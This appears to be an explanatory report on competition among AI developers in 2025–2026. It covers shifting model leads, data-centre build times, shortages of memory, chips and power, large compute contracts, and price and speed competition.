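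On METR's older task set, Grok 4 passed OpenAI's o3 in July 2025, with a time horizon of 109 minutes against 94. GPT-5 passed Grok 4 about a month later, with 138 minutes, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 passed GPT-5 in November, 109 days after GPT-5 came out. The ranges around these estimates overlap heavily, so the order of the models is uncertain.

Pretraining scores are one way to compare OpenAI with a company further behind, such as Microsoft. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data, with the text split the same way, and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, about four months earlier. Similar base models can still lead to different products, because so much depends on the reinforcement learning that follows.

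Chinese companies have been further behind. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In late 2025 it estimated that open-weight models from any country lagged by about three months on average. Both estimates predate most of this year's releases.

When progress speeds up, the same lag in days means a larger difference in ability. If time horizons double every seven months, a company seven months behind has models with half the leader's horizon. If they double every 3.6 months, its models have about a quarter of the leader's horizon. Faster progress also lets a rival close a fixed gap in ability sooner. A rival that improves by 15 points a year needs 73 days to close a three-point gap, while one that improves by 29 points a year needs only 38.

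Short leads reduce the reward for being first. Suppose having the best model earns a company an extra $10 million a day until a competitor matches it. A 100-day lead is then worth $1 billion and a 30-day lead $300 million, so an expensive effort to finish early is less likely to pay for itself when the lead is short.

But a delay also uses up a larger share of a short lead. A company that is a year ahead can spend ten extra days on testing and lose almost none of its lead. If its rival is only 30 days behind, it loses a third of its lead in those ten days, and if the rival is a week behind, it loses all of it. When companies are this close, a small extra effort can also decide who comes first, so each has a reason to make it.

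The balance between the two depends on what the leader gains. If the gain is mostly sales, a shorter lead is worth less. If the best model also speeds up its owner's research, even a brief lead might grow. A leader progressing twice as fast as its follower would extend its lead by a month every month, measured at the follower's pace. Companies should then hold the lead for longer, but the 12 changes of leader show no sign of that so far. However, those changes cover only models that Epoch AI could score, so a company could be pulling ahead with its unreleased models while its public ones keep trading places with its rivals'.

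## How chips, power and data centres limit the pace

A company that wants to widen its lead usually needs more computing power, so it has to find chips, electricity and data centre space. For a while, companies competed on how quickly they could build data centres. By late 2026, the parts were so scarce that reserving them years ahead mattered more than building quickly.

### How xAI built Colossus

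Elon Musk's company xAI built the Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, outsiders expected the work to take 24 months, but the first phase took 122 days, and doubling the system to 200,000 GPUs took another 92. NVIDIA says training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to Lockwood's notes on large computing clusters. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that the site also had about 30,000 newer GB200 chips by September 2025.

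The expansion may have taken longer than the 92 days xAI claims. The investment firm BOND assumed that the 92 days began when the first phase started operating at the end of August 2024, which would put the doubling in late November. Epoch AI dates the doubling to February 2025, about five and a half months after the first phase, although its dates could be off by three months.

xAI saved time by skipping the slowest steps. It moved into an empty Electrolux factory, as Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* describes, so it didn't have to construct a building. The local grid couldn't supply the 280 megawatts (MW) that the cluster needed, so xAI brought in mobile generators, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*.

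Aerial photographs from March 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre site. The civil rights organisation NAACP and the Southern Environmental Law Center then threatened to sue, arguing that xAI lacked the necessary air permits, as the Croatian outlet Bug reported in *Južnjački aktivisti protiv xAI-ja, budućeg najvećeg AI podatkovnog centra na svijetu*.

xAI powered its second site, Colossus 2, in the same way. In April 2026 the NAACP sued, alleging that xAI had installed at least 27 turbines without permits across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. xAI replied that the turbines sat on trailers and were therefore mobile, which would exempt them. Judge Debra Brown rejected that argument on October 30 and let the case proceed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). She had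 already refused to dismiss the case on national-security grounds, as the Justice Department had asked (Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*).

The court hasn't yet decided whether to order an immediate halt. In August the company promised to replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted power plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). If the court orders the turbines off before then, xAI could lose much of the time it saved.

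### Build times and computing power

Epoch AI measures data centres in H100 equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The table uses xAI's figure of 122 days for the first row and Epoch AI's estimates for the rest. The end dates in the last three rows are projections from June 2026.

| Site | Growth in H100 equivalents | Period | Months | Added per month |
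|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first phase | 0 to 100,000 | To September 2024 | 4 | 25,000 |
| Colossus 1, expansion | 100,000 to 200,000 | September 2024 to February 2025 | 5.5 | 18,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 280,000 to 1.1 million | October 2025 to July 2026 | 8.4 | 98,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 250,000 to 1 million | December 2025 to November 2026 | 10 | 73,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 92,000 to 1 million | October 2025 to October 2026 | 11.6 | 78,000 |

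The later projects took longer than the first phase of Colossus but added computing power three to four times as fast. Building a site from scratch takes even longer. Epoch AI puts the time for the largest sites at just over a year to about 3.6 years (GlobeSt, *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers*, 2026). Colossus 2 had the shortest projected time to one gigawatt (GW), at 12 months (Quartz, 2026).

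A slow project can still add a lot of capacity. Epoch AI's record of Meta's Hyperion site begins in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the first computing there in January 2028, with 3.7 million H100 equivalents. Averaged over the three-year wait, that is about 100,000 H100 equivalents a month, as fast as Colossus 2 grew between October and July.

Computing power can therefore keep growing after build times stop falling. A company that needs a year for each site can double its yearly additions by starting twice as many sites or making each one twice as large. Better chips also help. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every 7 months since August 2024, while the record for electrical capacity has doubled every 10 months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At those rates, computing power per watt doubles about every two years.

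Growth in the size of the largest single data centre will probably pause, though. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If the record kept doubling every 7 months, it would more than quadruple between July 2026 and October 2027, but Epoch AI projects that it will less than double. Two much larger sites should then return it to the trend around the start of 2028. Anyone looking only at the biggest data centre in early 2027 could mistake a gap between projects for a plateau.

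### Which part is scarcest

Chip fabrication comes first in the supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC makes chips for all the main AI chip designers. It expects its sales to grow 44 percent in dollar terms in 2026 and is investing $60–64 billion this year (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). The company has decided to build another factory for its 3-nanometre chips and expects to open it in the first half of 2028. New fabrication capacity therefore takes roughly a year and a half, even for an experienced manufacturer.

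TSMC then joins the processor and its memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. It greatly expands its packaging capacity every year but still can't fully meet demand, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026).

The memory on that base is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of chips that feed data to the processor quickly. The South Korean company SK hynix supplies nearly half the HBM market and expects memory shortages to last through 2030. In its October results, SK hynix (2026) said that long-term contracts already covered more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. It later told investors that its volumes were effectively sold out through 2029 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026). Demand for its HBM is twice what it can deliver (Mediafax, *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât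 oferta*, 2026). Macquarie analysts expect HBM prices to more than double in 2027 (UDN, *SK海力士財報超狂 上季獲利激增逾六倍攀新高 喊記憶體短缺至2030年*, 2026).

Power has the longest waits. The Vanguard USA cites an Oak Ridge report that buyers wait more than five years for some large gas turbines. Rules for connecting to the grid are also unsettled. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Construction can overlap with these waits. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network take another 150 days once the roof is on.

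Memory looks like the tightest constraint on the total supply of AI computing in late 2026. SK hynix benefits when customers believe that memory is scarce, but those customers are signing contracts of up to five years, which suggests that they do believe it. Power seems to hold back particular sites more than the whole industry. TSMC sent teams to inspect construction and power supply at American data centres, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that cloud companies were ready for more chips, according to UDN's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026). A company short of grid power can bring in generators or build elsewhere, but it can't replace the high-bandwidth memory in a chip designed around it.

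### From building to reserving

The leading developers use a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The world's total tripled that year, while OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If two companies with a combined 20 percent kept quadrupling their compute each year while the total tripled, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five.

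When suppliers have already sold the next few years of output, a company can't get more chips by building faster. It has to reserve supply before its rivals do, which leaves less for them. Companies are still racing, but they now compete on how early they sign and how much they promise to pay. GPU rental prices rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which fits with buyers competing for a limited supply.

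Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for computing capacity at Colossus 1 and 2, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing of May 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026; also reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). The companies later expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December (IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, 2026).

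SpaceX built data centres faster than its rivals, but its Grok models attracted less demand than theirs. It now rents all of Colossus 1 to a competitor. Its AI business took in $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly from renting out computing capacity, according to *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026).

Anthropic has signed several more contracts, which *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) lists from the company's prospectus. These are the largest with a stated amount.

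| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
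| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only after a breach or missed deliveries |

SpaceX can also end the deal with 90 days' notice, about as long as one large training run. After a rumour that the deal would end by mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). A longer contract would make a company less dependent on a rival's decisions but commit it to equipment that may become outdated. The Broadcom leases run for five years, and Epoch AI found that companies have used recent chip designs for frontier training for a median of 3.9 years after their release.

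Companies that make long commitments are also betting on future sales. Tom's Hardware estimates that these five deals will cost Anthropic an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $46 billion a year.

### Dividing chips between customers and research

A company also has to divide its existing chips among training new models, running experiments and serving customers. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and can't get more. It uses 50,000 for a three-month training run, 20,000 for experiments and 30,000 for customers. Customer demand then grows by half every six months.

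The company could move chips from training to serve every customer, or it could leave those chips in training and limit usage.

| Month | Chips needed to serve everyone | Chips left for training | Length of the same training run | Demand met if the split stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 3 months | 100% |
| 6 | 45,000 | 35,000 | 4.3 months | 67% |
| 12 | 67,500 | 12,500 | 12 months | 44% |
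| 18 | 101,250 | 0 | No run possible | 30% |

By month 12, a company that serves everyone needs a year for a training run that used to take three months, well beyond Epoch AI's 8.6-month limit. If it limits usage instead, it turns away more than half of the demand. It could avoid both problems by serving each customer with fewer chips. If efficiency also improved by half every six months, 30,000 chips would always be enough to serve everyone.

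Tom's Hardware calculates from Anthropic's accounts that revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the cost of serving paying customers grew only 2.3-fold. The share of computing spending that went to serving those customers fell from as much as 44 percent to 27 percent, and at least 66 percent went to training, research and internal use. These figures don't measure efficiency alone, because revenue can also rise when a company charges more for better models.

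But Anthropic stated in the prospectus that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages, and Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that the downtime was pushing some business clients to competitors. Anthropic's computing chief, Tom Brown, wrote in May that the new capacity at Colossus would serve customers, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026).

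Customers on flat monthly plans usually hit the limits first, because heavier use raises the company's costs but not its income. Companies can also use fewer chips by making a smaller model the default, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet, according to an interview in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

Shortages have also delayed releases, though the clearest case was brief. In February 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was out of GPUs, so GPT-4.5 went first to subscribers paying $200 a month and reached the $20 plan about a week later. OpenAI had already finished training the model, so the shortage delayed only its release. Anthropic seems to have protected its research in a similar way, which would explain how it could turn customers away while METR foresaw no clear shortage of compute for Anthropic's research over the next 12 months.

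### Export controls and Chinese companies

The United States has deliberately made AI hardware scarce for Chinese companies. It has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China since October 2022, and of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) since December 2024. It has also changed its rules several times on which weaker chips to allow.

Chinese developers responded partly by getting more out of the chips they could buy. DeepSeek reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China with slower links between chips. To compensate for the slow links, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. The run took about two months.

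The other response was to develop Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's Ascend site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. That is about 77,000 H100 equivalents, slightly less than the world's largest data centre had in August 2024. Chinese companies have larger sites, such as Alibaba's at Zhangbei, which had about 130,000 H100 equivalents in January 2026, an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

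By this measure, China's largest sites are about two years behind in computing power, yet its best models trailed the best American ones by only about seven months on average. The comparison is rough, because a company can train a model across several sites or rent chips abroad. Still, it suggests that efficient methods and the chance to learn from stronger models made up for much of the missing hardware.

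The chip shortage has redirected Chinese companies' work and probably slowed them as well, though nobody can observe how far they would have got with unlimited chips. Efficiency alone is unlikely to put them ahead, because DeepSeek published its methods and American companies can apply them on far more hardware. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are also trying to secure more supply by seeking long-term contracts for server memory, some of them through 2035, according to Korean media cited by Korea JoongAng Daily.

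### Whether borrowing, power or chips will slow growth

Epoch AI argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that borrowing is unlikely to be the next limit. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, and investors have since lent almost $50 billion for it. Broadcom, which profits from the chips' sale, guaranteed most of the loans for chips. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without a guarantee, charging 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the guaranteed debt. Anthropic also raised about $81 billion from its stock-market listing in November, according to IBTimes UK.

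The Information argues instead that capital is now scarcer than compute. A gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, so meeting the 156 GW of demand that McKinsey projects by 2030 could take $7 trillion or more. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth in spending depends more on lenders.

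SpaceX's plans will test both views. The company had 1.7 GW of computing capacity at the end of September (Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*). It expects about 3 GW by the end of the year and wants to add 10 GW in 2027, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026). At the broker's estimate of $30–50 billion per gigawatt, that addition would cost $300–500 billion. SpaceX expects to spend $35–40 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, which is at most $160 billion a year at that rate. The broker also doubts that the company can find enough land, power and chips in a single year.

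Power is more likely to affect where companies build data centres than whether they build them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 GW of demand would take about 90 percent of Britain's generating capacity, or half of France's. China and the United States can absorb that demand more easily. Within the United States, companies favour states such as Texas, which have plentiful gas and fewer regulatory obstacles.

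Chip supply looks more likely than borrowing to limit the pace in 2027, because memory makers have already committed so much of that year's output. But growth would slow more abruptly if lenders lost confidence, because they can stop lending within weeks, while memory supply takes years to change.

Over a longer period, the chip and financing limits merge. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply. Epoch AI calculates that they could then keep quadrupling their compute each year only if worldwide spending more than doubled annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Even flat spending would add more and better chips for years, so Epoch AI expects compute growth to slow rather than stop suddenly.

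## Competition on price and response speed

A company that can't get more chips can still serve more customers, or serve them faster, by using its chips more efficiently. Many observers expect competition to move this way as the leading models become hard to tell apart. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks models by a chess-style rating based on which of two answers people prefer. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503 points, and OpenAI was fourth with 1,481. With ratings that close, people would prefer Anthropic's answer only about 53 percent of the time. Stanford HAI concludes that competitive pressure is shifting towards cost, reliability and performance in particular fields.

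### DeepSeek's prices and Amodei's reply

Developers usually pay to use a model per million tokens, and they pay more for the text it writes (output) than for the text it reads (input). DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, cost $0.27 for input and $1.10 for output. Willison pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's best model, cost $3 and $15, or 11 and 14 times as much. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which reasons step by step, and reported that it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 (DeepSeek, 2025). R1's output cost $2.19, while o1's cost $60. DeepSeek also let anyone download R1 and sell access to it, so other companies could compete with DeepSeek on the price of R1.

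V3 was cheap to run mainly because its mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion, 11 times as many. Training V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, about an eleventh of Llama's 30.8 million. R1 has the same architecture as V3 but was trained further with reinforcement learning. Some commentators suspected DeepSeek of understating its training costs, but Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found this implausible.

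Dario Amodei replied that V3 was roughly what the existing trend predicted. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*, he said that costs had historically fallen about fourfold a year and that V3 was about a factor of two behind the best American models, so training it for an eighth of what those models had cost a year earlier would be normal. The factor of two was a competitor's estimate, and if V3 was really as good as those models, the trend explains only a fourfold saving. Amodei also noted that the price of running a model had fallen tenfold between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the better model (Willison).

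In an interview with Schneider, Amodei said that companies had spent more each year on better models even as costs fell, and that this growth in spending had outstripped the savings. A company that learns to train more cheaply can therefore use the savings to compete harder.

OpenAI's prices for reasoning models fell soon after R1 appeared. Eleven days later it released o3-mini at $4.40 per million output tokens, and in June 2025 it cut the price of o3 by 80 percent, to $8. R1 doesn't fully account for these lower prices, because OpenAI had announced o3-mini a month before R1 came out. DeepSeek had meanwhile quadrupled V3's output price from about $0.27 per million tokens when a 45-day promotion ended, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek-V3 ends promotional pricing, updates API service rates* (2025).

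### The price of a fixed level of ability

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen far faster than the price of the best model. An earlier edition of the AI Index tracked the cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5 on a general-knowledge test. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI compared its small GPT-5.6 Luna with the leading models of a year earlier. OpenAI said that a task that had cost a dollar on those models cost about 6 cents on Luna and finished nearly nine times faster.

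| Level of ability | Period | Fall in price | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 to October 2024 | $20 to $0.07 per million tokens | 19x |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 to June 2024 | Tenfold | 6x |
| Leading models of mid-2025 | One year, to July 2026 | $1 to 6 cents per task | 17x |

*The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026) gives a round figure of 10x a year, which is within this range. The estimates vary partly because they use different tests. OpenAI, which had a product to sell, also ran its own comparison. But even at the lowest rate in the table, a given ability costs a sixth as much after a year.

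A lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower bill. Models that reason longer use more tokens, and agents use even more. CNA's *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* reported in July 2026 that token prices had fallen over the past year while the cost of completing a task was rising. Businesses were giving models bigger jobs, and AI companies were moving these customers from flat subscriptions to usage-based charges.

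Prices for the best models have changed much less, and not all in one direction. OpenAI's o1 cost $60 per million output tokens at the end of 2024, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40. Anthropic's highest price rose from $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $50 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, then fell to $40 for Fable 5.2. Both companies still charge far more for their best models than for their cheaper ones, so competition hasn't moved entirely to price.

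### The price war of 2026

AI companies competed more openly on price in 2026. According to *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026), DeepSeek started a price war in May by permanently cutting the price of its V4 models by 75 percent. The table shows some of the changes that followed.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Price per million output tokens |
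|---|---|---|
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $6 → $1.20 |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 → $20, for three months |
| Mid-August | DeepSeek V4-Flash | $0.28 → $0.66, or $1.32 at peak hours |
| Mid-August | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.87 → $1.98, or $3.96 at peak hours |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | $10 |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $40, against $50 for Fable 5.1 |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $40, against $50 for GPT-6 Astra |

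The August prices come from Business Standard's *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%* and NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek Increases Prices For AI Services By Multiple Times* (2026). The September prices come from Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026), and the latest prices come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

OpenAI attributed July's 80 percent price cut to its larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it said had made the company's infrastructure more efficient. The Decoder reports that Sol rewrote software for the chips, which cut serving costs by 20 percent, and improved token generation by just over 15 percent. Together, these gains would lower costs by about 30 percent, so most of the price cut must have come from elsewhere, probably OpenAI's profit margin. Woolf (2026) observes in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by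 up to 80%* that without the cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task.

Still, the 30 percent shows how a lead in capability can become a lead in price, since a company with a better model can use it to make all its models cheaper to run.

DeepSeek raised its prices while its rivals cut theirs. It said the increases would help it allocate resources, and it charges half price outside Beijing's working hours to encourage customers to move less urgent jobs to quieter times. Companies short of chips have less reason to attract more work with low prices. By late September, OpenAI's price per output token for GPT-6 Luna was lower than even DeepSeek's off-peak August price for V4-Flash.

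Price wars can also make it harder to pay for the next model. The Decoder warns that lower prices could slow revenue growth at companies that have committed to spending enormous sums on infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic still charge their highest prices for their best models, which gives them a strong reason to keep producing better ones.

### Why faster answers cost more

Companies also compete on how fast a model answers, measured in tokens per second. The model generates one token at a time, and for each one the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read per second, therefore usually limits the speed.

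Reading the parameters takes the same time whether the chip is answering one request or many, so companies process requests in batches. But each request also has its own stored text, which the chip must read too. Roughly:

- time per token = (size of the parameters + number of requests × stored text per request) ÷ memory bandwidth

A hypothetical chip costs $3 an hour and reads 4,000 gigabytes a second. It runs a model whose parameters take up 40 gigabytes, and each request adds half a gigabyte.

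| Requests at once | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | $8.44 |
| 16 | 83 | 1,333 | $0.63 |
| 64 | 56 | 3,556 | $0.23 |
| 256 | 24 | 6,095 | $0.14 |

A user who has the chip to themselves gets answers four times as fast as one who shares it with 255 others, but pays about 60 times as much. A smaller speedup is much cheaper. Reducing the number of requests that share the chip from 256 to about 54 makes each answer 2.5 times faster and less than doubles the cost.

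In mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, different requests use different parameters, so the chip has to read more of the model as the batch grows. These models need large batches to reach their lowest cost.

A company can also speed up answers with speculative decoding. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, keeping those before the first mistake. If the small model guesses four tokens and each is right 80 percent of the time, the large model produces 3.4 tokens per pass on average instead of one. The checking uses computing power that would otherwise sit idle while the chip reads from memory. Large batches leave less idle capacity, so the technique helps less.

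### From special chips to fast modes

The start-ups Groq and Cerebras address the memory problem with specialised chips that keep a model's parameters in memory on the processor itself. This memory is much faster to read than separate memory chips, but it takes up a lot of silicon, so Groq needs hundreds of chips to hold a large model, and Cerebras makes single chips the size of a whole silicon wafer.

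In February 2024, Artificial Analysis measured Groq running Llama 2 70B at 241 tokens per second. That August, Cerebras advertised 450 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 70B, at $0.60 per million tokens. In December, DeepSeek announced that V3 ran at 60 tokens per second, three times the speed of V2. Groq and Cerebras were much faster, but they were serving open-weight models that other companies had trained, so a customer who wanted the best model couldn't get that speed.

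In 2026 the large companies began to sell extra speed on their own best models. According to *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war* (Moyo, 2026), OpenAI added a fast mode to GPT-5.6 Sol in July that responds up to 2.5 times faster. Anthropic offers the same maximum speed-up for Fable 5.2 at double the usual price, $16 for input and $80 for output. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that even in its ordinary mode, Fable 5.2 produces tokens up to 30 percent faster than Fable 5.1.

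Suppose a programmer is waiting for an agent to write 30,000 tokens, and the ordinary speed is 60 tokens per second. The fast mode cuts the wait from 8 minutes and 20 seconds to 3 minutes and 20 seconds and adds $1.20 to the cost of the output. At about $14 per hour saved, the fast mode makes sense for most professionals who would otherwise sit idle, but it is a waste of money for a job that runs overnight.

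Some companies now compete almost entirely on speed and price. In September 2026, TypeSafe AI launched Jev, a model that picks an option, gives a score or answers yes or no, with a probability attached, instead of writing text. It can answer in under half a second and costs $0.042 per million input tokens, with free output, according to The Indian Express' *Meet Jev, the new AI model built to make decisions*. Vercel, a software hosting company, replaced OpenAI's Luna with Jev to check whether its agents' commands were safe. One of its engineers said the results came back 5 to 18 times faster and were more accurate, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de IA que no escribe texto* (2026). Somebody still has to decide whether to trust an answer with a probability of 50 percent.

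Competition on response speed is better described as a new speed race than as a shift away from speed. Anthropic released its fast mode for Fable 5.2 together with a more capable model, a lower price and about 55 percent fewer mistaken safety blocks on legitimate requests. Faster answers may also help a company develop its next model, since agents can finish long tasks sooner.

### What buyers choose

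Vercel also runs a gateway, which lets developers reach many companies' models through one connection. It handles more than 100 trillion tokens a month, and Vercel publishes monthly figures on what customers use. These figures support both the view that buyers want the newest model and the view that they want the cheapest.

The six-week half-life of a model on this gateway is the best evidence for the first view. TechRadar reports that a model's use peaks within four weeks of launch. According to Clubic, three out of four teams that had used the model moved to another in the month after the peak. Four in five went to a newer version, and six in ten went to a different company. The fatigue with constant launches that CNBC reported in September hasn't stopped this switching.

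The growth of open-weight models supports the second view. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) gives the figures for April and June, and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), also from Vercel, gives those for July. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* gives the August figures, which Vercel published in September. Infobae covers the October report.

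| Data for 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| October report | Over 70% | About a quarter |

August's shares imply that a closed-model token cost nearly eight times as much on average as an open-weight one. OpenRouter, another gateway, shows a similar pattern. Tunguz found that six models handled 80 percent of its traffic in the week of August 10. They scored about 77 percent as high as the best model and cost a fortieth as much as Fable 5.

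The drop in spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's best model, shows how quickly buyers leave an expensive model when a cheaper one will do. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, paired an August Financial Times report on the model's trouble attracting users with July billing data from Ramp, a company-card provider. Fable 5 accounted for 8 percent of spending on Anthropic's models, and the cheaper Opus 4.8 for 28 percent. On Vercel's gateway, Fable 5's share of all spending fell from 13.2 percent in July to 4.9 percent in August, after Anthropic released Opus 5 at half the price. Nine in ten teams using Fable 5 cut back.

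But price alone doesn't explain this. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September at the same price as Fable 5.1, which had come out two days before. In its first 12 days, Astra took 7.7 percent of all gateway spending, more than twice Fable 5.1's share. Buyers were willing to pay $50 for a model they thought was worth it. Weak demand for Fable 5 also didn't hurt Anthropic much at first. Its annual revenue rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, mostly from other models.

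### How far to trust gateway data

Gateways attract customers who want to switch easily. On Vercel's gateway, changing models takes one line of code. A large company with a long contract, staff training and security reviews can't switch as quickly, so the six-week half-life probably overstates how quickly the whole market turns over.

Gateway data also leaves out most of what people buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. a16z's *State of AI* (2025) put OpenRouter's traffic at more than 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, while OpenAI's developer service handled about 8.6 trillion a day in October. Developers who use a gateway are probably more interested in cheap models than those who buy directly from a lab, which would inflate the open-weight share. Vercel's data would understate that share in other ways, because it counts only four open-weight developers and omits companies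 that run downloaded models on their own chips.

Vercel also values every token at list price, so its spending figures ignore discounts. Ramp's data, which come from the bills of 70,000 companies, also show low spending on Fable 5, so that result doesn't depend on gateway customers alone. The exact open-weight shares and the half-life have no second source to support them.

### Why the newest and the cheapest can both win

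Buyers divide their work between models. In coding, the gateway's largest use, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens in July, while Anthropic received more than 80 percent of the spending. The average price per token fell 13.6 percent that month, but it would have stayed about the same if customers had kept June's mix of models. A quarter of the larger teams cut their cost per token by more than 30 percent, and another quarter paid at least 20 percent more per token.

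A sensible buyer would use both kinds of model, depending on how much a failure costs to fix. Suppose the best model costs $2 per task and succeeds 90 percent of the time, while a cheap one costs 5 cents and succeeds 70 percent of the time. The expected cost of a task is the model's price plus the chance of failure times the cost of fixing a failure. The cheap model is therefore the better choice when a failure costs less than $9.75 to fix, and the best model is the better choice when it costs more.

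| Cost of fixing a failure | Total with the best model | Total with the cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2.10 | $0.35 |
| $9.75 | $2.98 | $2.98 |
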